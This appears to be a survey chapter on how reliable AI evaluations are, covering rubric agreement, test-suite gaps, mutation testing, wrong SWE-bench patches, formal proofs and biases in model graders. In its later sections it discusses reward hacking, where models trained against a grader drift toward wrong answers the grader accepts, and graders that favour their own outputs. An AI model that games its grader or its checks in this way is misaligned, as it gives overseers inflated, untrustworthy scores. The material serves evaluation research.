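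Cleaning a rubric this way is good practice for a benchmark, since a score based on unclear criteria means little. But the agreement figures then apply only to rubrics cleaned the same way. An evaluator who writes 20 criteria in an afternoon and gives them to GPT-5.4 shouldn't expect 89% or 91% accuracy. Having two experts mark a small sample first would show which criteria need rewriting and cost far less than grading thousands of answers against them.

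### Errors that an average hides

In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of doctors marked 82,500 criteria for answers to medical questions. Agreement between the groups averaged 0.77 in macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. It ranged from 0.71 for answers written by Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 for those by DeepSeek V3.2. Doctors often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

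GPT-5.1's average agreement with the two groups of doctors was 0.76, almost the same as the doctors' agreement with each other. But it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the doctors, so its scores would make the models look 14 to 17 points worse. Zheng and colleagues chose it as the main grader partly to get a conservative estimate. The bias affected the ranking less, since a more lenient grader trained on doctors' verdicts produced a top five with four of the same models. GPT-5.1's scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many criteria an answer meets.

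A model grader can also agree with experts on average and still miss the most serious errors. Nagl describes a Polish study in which models wrote three legal judgments for a professional exam. The examiners failed all three because of fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. A model grader that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a grader can miss a fatal mistake even with a task-specific rubric.

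High agreement on individual criteria can also hide serious errors. Suppose each answer about a medicine is graded on 20 criteria, one of which is the maximum dose, and 5% of answers give a dangerous dose. A grader that marks the other 19 criteria perfectly but always passes the dose is right on 99.75% of criteria, yet it misses every dangerous answer. If many other criteria were unmet, this failure would barely lower balanced accuracy over the whole rubric.

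Evaluators should therefore report how often the grader catches violations of each blocker, separately from its overall accuracy. A random sample may contain too few violations to measure this. If 5% of answers gave a dangerous dose, a sample of 200 would include only about ten of them.

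## Experiments that add tests or plant faults

When a random sample contains too few violations to show whether a grader catches them, researchers can plant some. To check a test suite this way, they plant known faults in programs and count how many the existing tests catch. In the other kind of test-suite experiment, they add tests, rerun the old programs and count how many verdicts change, which takes only computer time.

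### A fourth test and a planted fault

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* gives an example of what an added test can reveal. One HumanEval task is to return the elements that two lists share, in increasing order and without repeats. Slightly simplified, ChatGPT's answer was:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line does everything the task requires. The third turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets don't keep their elements in order.

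| First list | Second list | Correct result | Function's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | **8, 1, 6** |

The function passes the first three tests, which come from HumanEval, by luck. A small set usually lists whole numbers below 8 in increasing order, but it lists 8 before 1, so the fourth test exposes the mistake.

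Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting faults in a program. As *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains, researchers make small changes to the program, and each changed version is a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if their results differ from those for the original program; otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Here are four mutants of the median function from earlier, run against the same four tests:

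| Change to the reference solution | Result |
|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)` becomes `list(xs)` | killed: the median of 3, 1, 2 comes out as 1 |
| `n // 2` becomes `(n - 1) // 2` | killed: the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 comes out as 2 |
| `sorted(xs)` becomes `sorted(set(xs))` | survives |
| `sorted(xs)` becomes `sorted(xs, reverse=True)` | survives |

The mutation score is 2/4, or 50%. The third mutant drops repeated numbers, so it gives the median of 1, 1, 1, 5 as 3 instead of 1. It survives because no test list contains a repeat, which is a gap in the tests. The fourth mutant is correct, because sorting a list backwards doesn't change its median. A test that killed it would reject a correct program, so someone has to look at the survivors before concluding that the tests are inadequate.

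### Early results on contests and HumanEval

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), about DeepMind's system for programming contests, measured how many accepted programs were wrong. For each set of tests, the researchers randomly chose 50 problems the model had solved and examined one accepted program per problem by hand.

| Problems and tests | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
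|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
| APPS, an earlier collection of coding problems | 21.0 | 60% |
| AlphaCode's contest problems, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| AlphaCode's contest problems, improved tests | 203.7 | 4% |

The researchers created new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping characters. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests, which accounts for part of the improvement. Two of 50 accepted programs were wrong (4%), so the true rate could be as high as 14%. Another 42% gave correct answers but were too slow.

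These rates are high partly because the model generated up to a million programs for each contest problem. If one attempt in 100,000 produced a wrong program that passed the tests, a million attempts would produce about ten. Someone who generates one program per problem should see a smaller share of false acceptances.

EvalPlus, the system behind *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, enlarged HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764.1 in 2023. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, software generated many variations on them, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of its 145 accepted programs failed the larger suite. Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% vs. 73.2%) but above it on the larger suite (67.1% vs. 63.4%).

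Taking expected outputs from a reference solution is risky because the solution may be wrong, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were defective. One date checker rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. A test based on it would have failed any program that correctly accepted 31 December. The EvalPlus team rewrote the reference solutions and, for 83 tasks, added rules defining valid inputs, so that no program would fail for mishandling an input it should never receive.

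EvalPlus also provides evidence on how well planted faults represent real ones. It compared several ways of choosing a small subset of the new tests. A subset that killed the same mutants as the full suite lowered GPT-4's score only to 82.9%, less than half of the full drop, while one that caught the same wrong programs by other models lowered it to 78.7%. Small, rule-based changes evidently imitate models' mistakes poorly. Researchers have since used language models to write the mutants. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model is given HumanEval's original tests and has to write a program that passes them but fails at least one of EvalPlus's.

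### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. They ran these tests on the reference solutions and on patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

One task, from the charting library seaborn, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test leaves out values from both x and y. An added test leaves out only an x value, which makes a patch from an IBM system stop with an error, although the reference solution works.

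| | SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches caught by added tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches caught by repairing the parser | 64 | 79 |
| Total, counting each patch once | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard places that changed | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

Repairs to the parser exposed almost half of the false acceptances on SWE-bench Verified. The parser had misread test names in the log when a result ran over two lines, so the harness missed some failures, and better tests would not have fixed this.

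Each of the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified lost only 0.6 to 1.4 points, but many ranks changed because the scores were so close. The top two systems, at 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%. The true number of false acceptances is probably higher, since GPT-4o identified inadequate tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks and could easily have missed others.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compared 877 accepted patches from three systems with the reference solutions. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so Wang and colleagues first ran the rest of each project's tests. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%.

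They then had a model write tests designed to pass with one patch and fail with the other. These tests revealed different behavior in 260 patches (29.6%). In one case, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The reference solution corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The model's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate.

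However, a patch that differs from the reference isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the task description didn't specify the relevant behavior. For example, one task was to support saving and reloading a chart. The reloaded chart keeps access to its drawing surface with the reference solution but not with the model's patch, and the task description doesn't mention this access.

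Counting only the definite errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates scores by about 6 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual review of 251 patches from one system, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

Newer systems have lost more points. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by planting plausible errors and writing tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

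Some of the first SWE-ABS tests were faulty. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular details of the reference solution. They revised or removed these tests. Some of the remaining rejections may still be debatable, given how many patches Wang and colleagues couldn't classify.

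### Planted faults that were too easy

In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced RAL-Bench, a benchmark in which models write whole applications from a short description. To check its tests, they planted two defects in each of 38 projects. The functional tests caught all 76, while a separate set of tests for unusual inputs caught 37.5%.

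A perfect score suggests that the planted defects were obvious. Each project has only 10 to 19 functional tests, and the largest project has about 109,500 lines of code. Even 19 tests can't check most of what a program that large does. The experiment shows that the tests detect major failures, but not how many subtle mistakes they would miss.

RAL-Bench's tests also require particular module and package names. When GPT-5.2 wrote a program for hiding messages in images, the program passed 17% of the functional tests. After Pan and colleagues gave the model the names, the score rose to 67%. They attribute most of the improvement to fixing mismatched names, not to better behavior.

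### Test suites written by coding agents

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, measured both kinds of error at once. A coding agent receives one written requirement, a project's code and a reference program, and has to write inputs and checks that decide whether any program meets the requirement. Zhong and colleagues then run its checks on three kinds of program:

- the reference program, which meets the requirement;
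- a program with a planted violation that the project's original tests miss;
- one or more valid alternatives, which differ from the reference only in ways the requirement allows.

The detection rate is the share of the 291 tasks in which the checks reject the violation. The false alarm rate is the share in which they reject the reference or a valid alternative. Faithfulness is the share in which they get every verdict right.

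| Agent's model | Detection | False alarms | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol and GLM-5.3 were practically tied on faithfulness. GPT-5.6-sol scored almost 8 points higher on detections but also raised more false alarms, which an experiment that counted only detections would have missed.

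In one task, from the astronomy library astropy, a function must raise a particular error if its input is anything other than None, a string or a cosmological model. The planted violation makes the function accept numbers without raising the error. GPT-5.6-sol's checks called the function with numbers and required the error. They also called it with strings and valid models but didn't require a particular result, because the requirement doesn't specify one. This kept the checks from rejecting valid programs.

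Agents were often unfaithful to the written requirement because they copied the reference program. On 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues secretly gave agents the program that violated the requirement as their reference. The agents were told to follow the written requirement, but their faithfulness still fell by 19 to 31 points. They rejected the correct program in 12% to 41% of tasks, compared with 0% to 15% before.

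Most of the failures came from checks that were too weak, so more inputs wouldn't have fixed them. When the researchers supplied inputs known to expose the violations, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed about three-quarters of those they had missed before.

The planted violations are harder to catch than average because each had to get past the project's own tests. The false alarm rates are minimums, because a check that demands too much counts as a false alarm only if one of the benchmark's valid programs fails it.

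### When another test does more harm than good

A program must pass every test, so adding one can only turn passes into failures. This removes false acceptances but can create false rejections. Suppose each new test has a 5% chance of catching a given wrong program and a 0.1% chance of failing a given right one, independently of the other tests:

| Tests added | Wrong programs that still pass | Right programs that still pass | Difference |
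|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99% | 39 points |
| 50 | 8% | 95% | 87 points |
| 100 | 1% | 90% | 90 points |
| 500 | 0% | 61% | 61 points |

The difference, TPR − FPR, determines how much of a real gap between two models shows up in their scores. Here it peaks at about 80 tests and then declines, because hardly any wrong programs are left to catch. Real tests aren't independent, and one mistaken assumption can affect hundreds of them at once, as HumanEval's faulty date checker could have done.

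Evaluators therefore need to check new tests against varied correct solutions, not just the reference solution, because the tests' expected results may have come from it. If a test wrongly rejects one in ten correct approaches, checking it against one randomly chosen correct solution would miss the problem 90% of the time, while checking it against 30 independent ones would miss it 4% of the time. AlphaCode's researchers had 30 because contestants had already solved the problems. A bug in a large project may have only one known fix, in which case evaluators need to collect others from different models and have a person review any that the new tests reject.

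### What a proof would settle

A machine-checked proof avoids the need to choose test inputs. Someone writes a formal specification, a precise statement of which inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. Software then checks a proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. An attempt to prove ChatGPT's `common` function correct would have failed even if nobody had thought to test 6, 8 and 1.

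But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. Suppose the specification for `common` says that the output must be in increasing order, have no repeats and contain only elements found in both lists. A program that always returns an empty list meets all three conditions, and a proof of this would be valid, because the specification doesn't require every shared element to appear.

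In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the specifications of 1,006 programming problems, each with a proved Rust solution. They call a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if no incorrect program does. Like tests, specifications can cause false rejections (if unsound) or false acceptances (if incomplete).

To check completeness, they collected an average of about 2,250 wrong answers per problem, using mutants and altered outputs, and tested whether the specification accepted any. This exposed 60 incomplete specifications. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number is missing. The program's proof was valid, but the specification had also allowed answers such as −9 and −8.

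Requiring models to supply proofs would also have failed many working programs. GPT-5.5 wrote code that passed the tests for 97.5% of the problems, but produced an acceptable specification, program and proof together for only 6.8%, with one attempt at each. Proofs were the hardest part. When GPT-5.5 was given the correct program and specification, it completed the proof for 13.8% of the problems in one attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, it reached 48.5% when it could revise its proof up to ten times using the checker's error messages.

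Benchmark developers can use proofs even when models submit only ordinary code. Xie and colleagues generated the expected outputs for an average of 246 tests per problem with programs proved to meet their specifications. An online judge had also accepted each program, which guards against a mistake in the specification. The tests are therefore less likely to inherit an error like the one in HumanEval's date checker.

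## Experiments on what sways a model grader

Researchers can test a model grader much as they would a test suite, by changing one thing in what it grades and checking whether the verdict changes. Some changes should not affect the verdict, such as showing the same two answers in the opposite order, while others should, such as changing "heat does not destroy the toxin" to "heat destroys the toxin". The test needs both kinds of change, because a grader that passes everything would get a perfect result on the harmless changes and miss every harmful one.

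### The order of two answers

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that model graders comparing two answers most often leaned towards the first, according to *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). Some newer graders lean towards the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries being compared. It chose the second summary in 794 of them and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts and had almost no overall preference for either position.

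*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* also reports how often graders that had to name a winner reversed their verdict when the order within each of 1,200 pairs was swapped. The rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing each winner by coin toss would reverse about 50% of verdicts.

Stronger graders are usually less swayed by the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the two answers in each comparison in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons. The smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, while four releases of the MiniMax M2 model did so on 12% to 15%. Norman and colleagues likewise found less position bias in leading models than in small, cheap ones.

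A capable grader can still be sensitive to the order of the options on some tasks. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects. When it chose correctly in one order but picked the flawed design in the other, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time.

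A smaller effect appears in *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Swapping the order of the answers changed the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout by at most 2 percentage points. However, accuracy can stay stable even when many verdicts change. Suppose a grader is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 20, and always picks the first answer on the other 20. If the better answer comes first in half of those 20, the grader scores 70% in either order, even though swapping the answers changes its verdict on a fifth of the pairs.

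The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of grading calls and can produce many ties, but it stops position from deciding the winner. But *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that averaging over orders doesn't correct the grader's preferences, so it doesn't help when the grader prefers the worse answer in both orders.

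### Longer answers

Researchers had also reported by 2023 that model graders favored long answers. The clearest test is to add text that contributes nothing. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to LLMBar answers and measured a bias of 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 13% for the MiniMax models.

Most other evidence comes from answers that differ in content as well as length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing US doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the ranking, after controlling for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations, the rise reached 3 places. Some of this rise may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete.

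Comparing graders with people helps separate the two explanations. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), most of the twelve graders favored longer answers more than people did on most criteria, so the near-zero effect of length that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench doesn't apply everywhere.

Jahan and colleagues call GPT-4o biased towards long answers because it chose the longer one in 248 (59%) of its 419 disagreements with people. But they don't report how often people preferred the shorter answer. If people did so in 59% of all pairs, a grader that made mistakes at random would produce the same figure.

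Evaluators can adjust scores for length. In 2024, the AlpacaEval benchmark adopted a method that uses a statistical model to estimate how much length contributes to the verdicts, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. The adjustment can also remove deserved credit, for example when an answer about leftover rice is longer because it includes storage advice that another answer omits.

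Benchmark builders can instead control the length of the answers they include. RewardBench's builders tried to keep the preferred answer from being the longer one, but *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they overcorrected. The preferred answer was longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time.

They also trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer from surface features such as length and punctuation. These programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels in four public benchmarks, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader could therefore reach that level of agreement with people without understanding the answers. Padding a fixed set of answers tests length bias better than measuring agreement on such a benchmark.

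### Answers from the grader's own model

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could recognize their own news summaries and tended to favor them. Such a preference may be justified if the model's own answer is better. Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how different graders rank the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other graders − rank from the answer's own model

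A model's bias is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other models do on average. If the others place the answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is two places. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32.

Counting how often a model prefers its own answers would be a misleading measure of bias, because the count also depends on how good those answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the graders as a whole also put it first by a wide margin, and its bias was 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but the other graders ranked them even lower.

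The graders didn't know which models had written the answers. Revealing the models' names lowered the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent the bias. Removing the rubric left it almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The study can't show whose rankings were right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. *PRIMEAPE* includes human preferences for comparison, and most graders there also favored models from their own family more than people and unrelated graders did.

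Only some models favor their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight preferred their own answer, nine preferred the other, and three had no clear preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having graders score selections that models had made instead of text that models had written. Self-preference then disappeared when the graders didn't know which model had made the selection. Labeling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, whichever model had made it. Together with Ansari and colleagues' results, this suggests that graders respond mainly to a familiar style, or to an idea of a good answer that they share with the writer. A label such as "yours" may also affect a grader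 more than a model name it doesn't connect with itself.

Model graders can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned the tests for 177 coding problems into 5,685 yes-or-no criteria. Graders had to decide from the code whether it would pass each one. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but its false acceptance rate was 20 times as high on its own programs as on those of unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

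Mistakes by models that program well may simply be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups by how often all the graders misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the groups. Some of this apparent favoritism may come from repeated misunderstanding, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program is likely to misunderstand it again when grading the program.

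On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for how strictly it grades in general. That difference could change the ranking of leading models. Self-preference was considerably weaker when models graded with rubrics than when they compared two answers directly.

A panel of models from five families reduced the bias further, but did not remove it. With eight equal votes, a model that moves its own answer up by 1.22 places improves its average rank by only 1.22/8 = 0.15 places. Excluding each model's own vote removes this gain, but then a different panel grades each model, and one panel may be stricter than another. Using graders from families with no model in the comparison avoids both problems, if good enough graders are available.

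### Wording, layout and finer scales

RAND has released free software for running several of these checks on any model grader. The software makes altered copies of an output, has people review them if necessary, and measures how often the grader gives the expected verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test four graders on school essays and on two sets of replies to harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows the average for the four graders.

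| Change to the text | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only, three versions | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer, same content | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | – | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting affects graders more than paraphrasing does. The first row makes that doubtful for essays, where graders gave the expected score to only 38% of unchanged copies. The graders had to match an exact score from 1 to 6 and were often off by a point. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than layout changes. Each test also used only about ten texts, so a few verdicts could change the pattern. The result for unchanged copies is still useful because it shows how much of the apparent effect of a change is inconsistency in the grading.

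Jahan and colleagues found that, on long answers, spelling changes lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11% of its original value and synonym replacements lowered it by 3%. They also tested whether a grader that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. GPT-4o was inconsistent in this way in 4.7% of the cases tested, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, got a different result for synonyms. Of the changes they made to students' short science answers, replacing words with synonyms caused the largest drop in Qwen 2.5-72B's accuracy. In some cases the changed verdict was justified, because the automatic substitution, though intended to be harmless, had altered the meaning or broken the grammar.

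In the same study, the grader agreed with experts less often when it had to make finer distinctions. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it agreed with them 76% of the time and kappa was 0.51. With five labels, agreement fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34. The five labels are categories such as "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", not marks from 1 to 5, so the result may not apply to every numerical scale, but it fits the earlier finding that graders agreed less when a rubric allowed partial marks.

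Deng and colleagues also tested sending uncertain cases to people. They ran the grader ten times on each answer and accepted a label only if enough runs agreed.

| | Answers graded by the model | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, loose threshold | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two labels, strict threshold | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five labels, loose threshold | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five labels, strict threshold | 54.0% | 64.1% |

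With two labels, the strict threshold sent another 12.6% of answers to people. The grader had been right on about half of these, so deferral found cases where its verdict was unreliable. But nearly three-quarters of the grader's mistakes remained, because it made them consistently across runs. Deferral works best when people also check a random sample of the answers where all the runs agree.

### A new grader, a new score

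If a company replaces its model grader and its product's score rises by 4 points, the new grader may be more accurate or may have a different bias. Yang and colleagues studied this problem by having four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 grade the same answers.

Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 62% with the next smallest. Further increases in size brought smaller or inconsistent gains, and on another benchmark, PandaLM, the largest model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (77% vs. 78%). None of the MiniMax updates made a statistically significant difference. GLM-5.1 was the best grader on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on votes from Chatbot Arena.

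Adding votes from the same grader hardly helped. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B were right 48% of the time on LLMBar, compared with 46% for one, because its errors had a correlation above 0.94. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In RAND's tests on transcripts of AI agents, the best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same as the two best single graders.

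Debate between graders seemed to work much better, with accuracy rising by 24 points to 89.7% when Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 exchanged arguments for up to three rounds. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so Qwen3-4B may just have adopted its verdicts. The software also recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a grader's opening verdict, and didn't count how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from verdicts that became readable in later rounds.

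Anyone who replaces a grader should have the new one mark the old outputs too, including a sample that people have marked. Otherwise a change in the score could come from the grader, the product or both.

### Changes that a grader should notice

All these tests of order, length and style measure whether a verdict stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it. Chen and colleagues also measured whether a verdict changes when it should, using sentences that report scientific results. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made a claim more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, decided whether the new version claimed more than the evidence supported.

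The seven graders, mostly small or inexpensive models, scored the sentences. Chen and colleagues then set each grader's threshold so that the grader's verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits, such as changes in tone or word order.

| Type of edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 5.5% |
| Claim widened | 38.3% |
| Claim made more certain | 26.2% |
| **All edits that should change the verdict** | **31.9%** |

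Even the best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits that should have mattered. The removal of a cautious word was detected least often, at 21%. Stronger models may do better, and a grader may notice a change without thinking it large enough to change the verdict. The harmless edits don't include padding, because the human reviewers couldn't agree on whether it changed the meaning. The paper's abstract describes how telling a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overstatement, but the main text lists this effect as not yet measured.

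Graders can also miss changes in long transcripts. RAND's software altered records of AI agents' work to introduce rule violations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick caught 14 of 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports an accidental change in model outputs. Fetanat reran an evaluation of three versions of a small Qwen model on 421 coding problems: the base model, a version trained further with test results as the reward, and a version trained further with a model grader's approval as the reward. In the original run, all three wrote invalid Python less than 1% of the time. In the new run, the two trained versions wrote invalid Python on about two-thirds of attempts, usually because of a mismatched bracket.

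The damage barely changed the grader's score. With 32 attempts per problem, the grader-trained version's score fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The next table gives results from the new run with 128 attempts.

| | Base model | Trained on tests | Trained on a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are valid Python | 99.6% | 37.0% | 33.1% |
| Grader approves at least one | 97.2% | 95.3% | 96.4% |
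| Grader approves at least one valid program | 97.2% | 66.3% | 66.5% |
| At least one passes the tests | 44.2% | 30.2% | 28.3% |

The grader approved 61% of the grader-trained version's invalid programs and 83% of its valid ones. Such mistakes matter more when many attempts are allowed, as with AlphaCode's contest programs. With a single attempt, the grader's score for this version would be 68%, or 28% if programs also had to be valid Python.

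The test scores make the grader look worse than it was. Many problems don't state the function name that the tests use, so correct programs can fail. When Fetanat supplied the names, the base model's score on those problems rose from 12% to 79%. The missing names don't affect the syntax result, since none of the 70,239 invalid programs passed the tests.

The grader had a reference solution for every problem but still didn't check each line. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of valid programs beside any model grader's score. Checking syntax takes almost no computing time and doesn't require running the code.

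### Training a model on its score

Developers also use graders in training. The model writes many answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This rewards wrong answers that the grader accepts just as much as right ones. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of answer | Grader passes | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
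| Right | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong, usually caught | 10% | 49% | 0% |
| Wrong, always missed | 100% | 1% | 80% |
| **Grader's score** | | **51%** | **98%** |
| **Truly right** | | **50%** | **20%** |

Before training, the grader's score is almost perfect, and its false acceptance rate is about 12%. After training, that rate is 100%, because the only wrong answers left are ones it always accepts. Error rates measured before training are therefore unreliable afterwards. Using them to correct the final score would give (0.98 − 0.118) / (0.90 − 0.118) = 1.10, or an impossible 110% correct.

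Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training against a learned scorer can raise the score while true quality falls, as Fetanat notes. Fetanat also cites research from 2026 in which models learned to exploit automatic checkers, so replacing a model grader with a program doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to worsen the problem when a model trains on its own verdicts, but they didn't test this.

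Fetanat's experiment compares a training score with an independent measure, but it doesn't show that training against a grader caused the damage, because the version trained on tests broke in the same way. Both versions had worked in the original run, so the fault may have arisen when the saved models were loaded, but missing records make it impossible to tell.

The version trained on tests was 14 points behind the base model on tests, so its decline would have been noticeable on the same kind of measure used in its training. The version trained on a grader was less than 1 point behind the base model on the grader's score, and only the tests and the syntax check showed how much worse it was.

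Developers therefore need a measure that they never use in training, such as a separate set of tests or experts' marks on a fresh sample of outputs. They should repeat it during training, since it may agree with the grader early on but not later. If the training score keeps rising while the independent measure stalls or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the grader rather than to do the task.

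## Experiments that change the weights

Researchers can also keep the answers and marks fixed and change only how the marks combine into a score. If the new score agrees better with people's choices, or falls further when an answer contains a serious error, the improvement must come from the weights.

### Errors in the main point of an answer

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) compares two incorrect model answers to the question of how many planets the solar system has. Each answer is a paragraph that gives the number, lists the planets in order and adds some background. One gives the number as nine, and the other swaps Earth and Venus in the list. Ordinary claim checking gives both the same high precision and recall, because each has one mistake among many correct claims.

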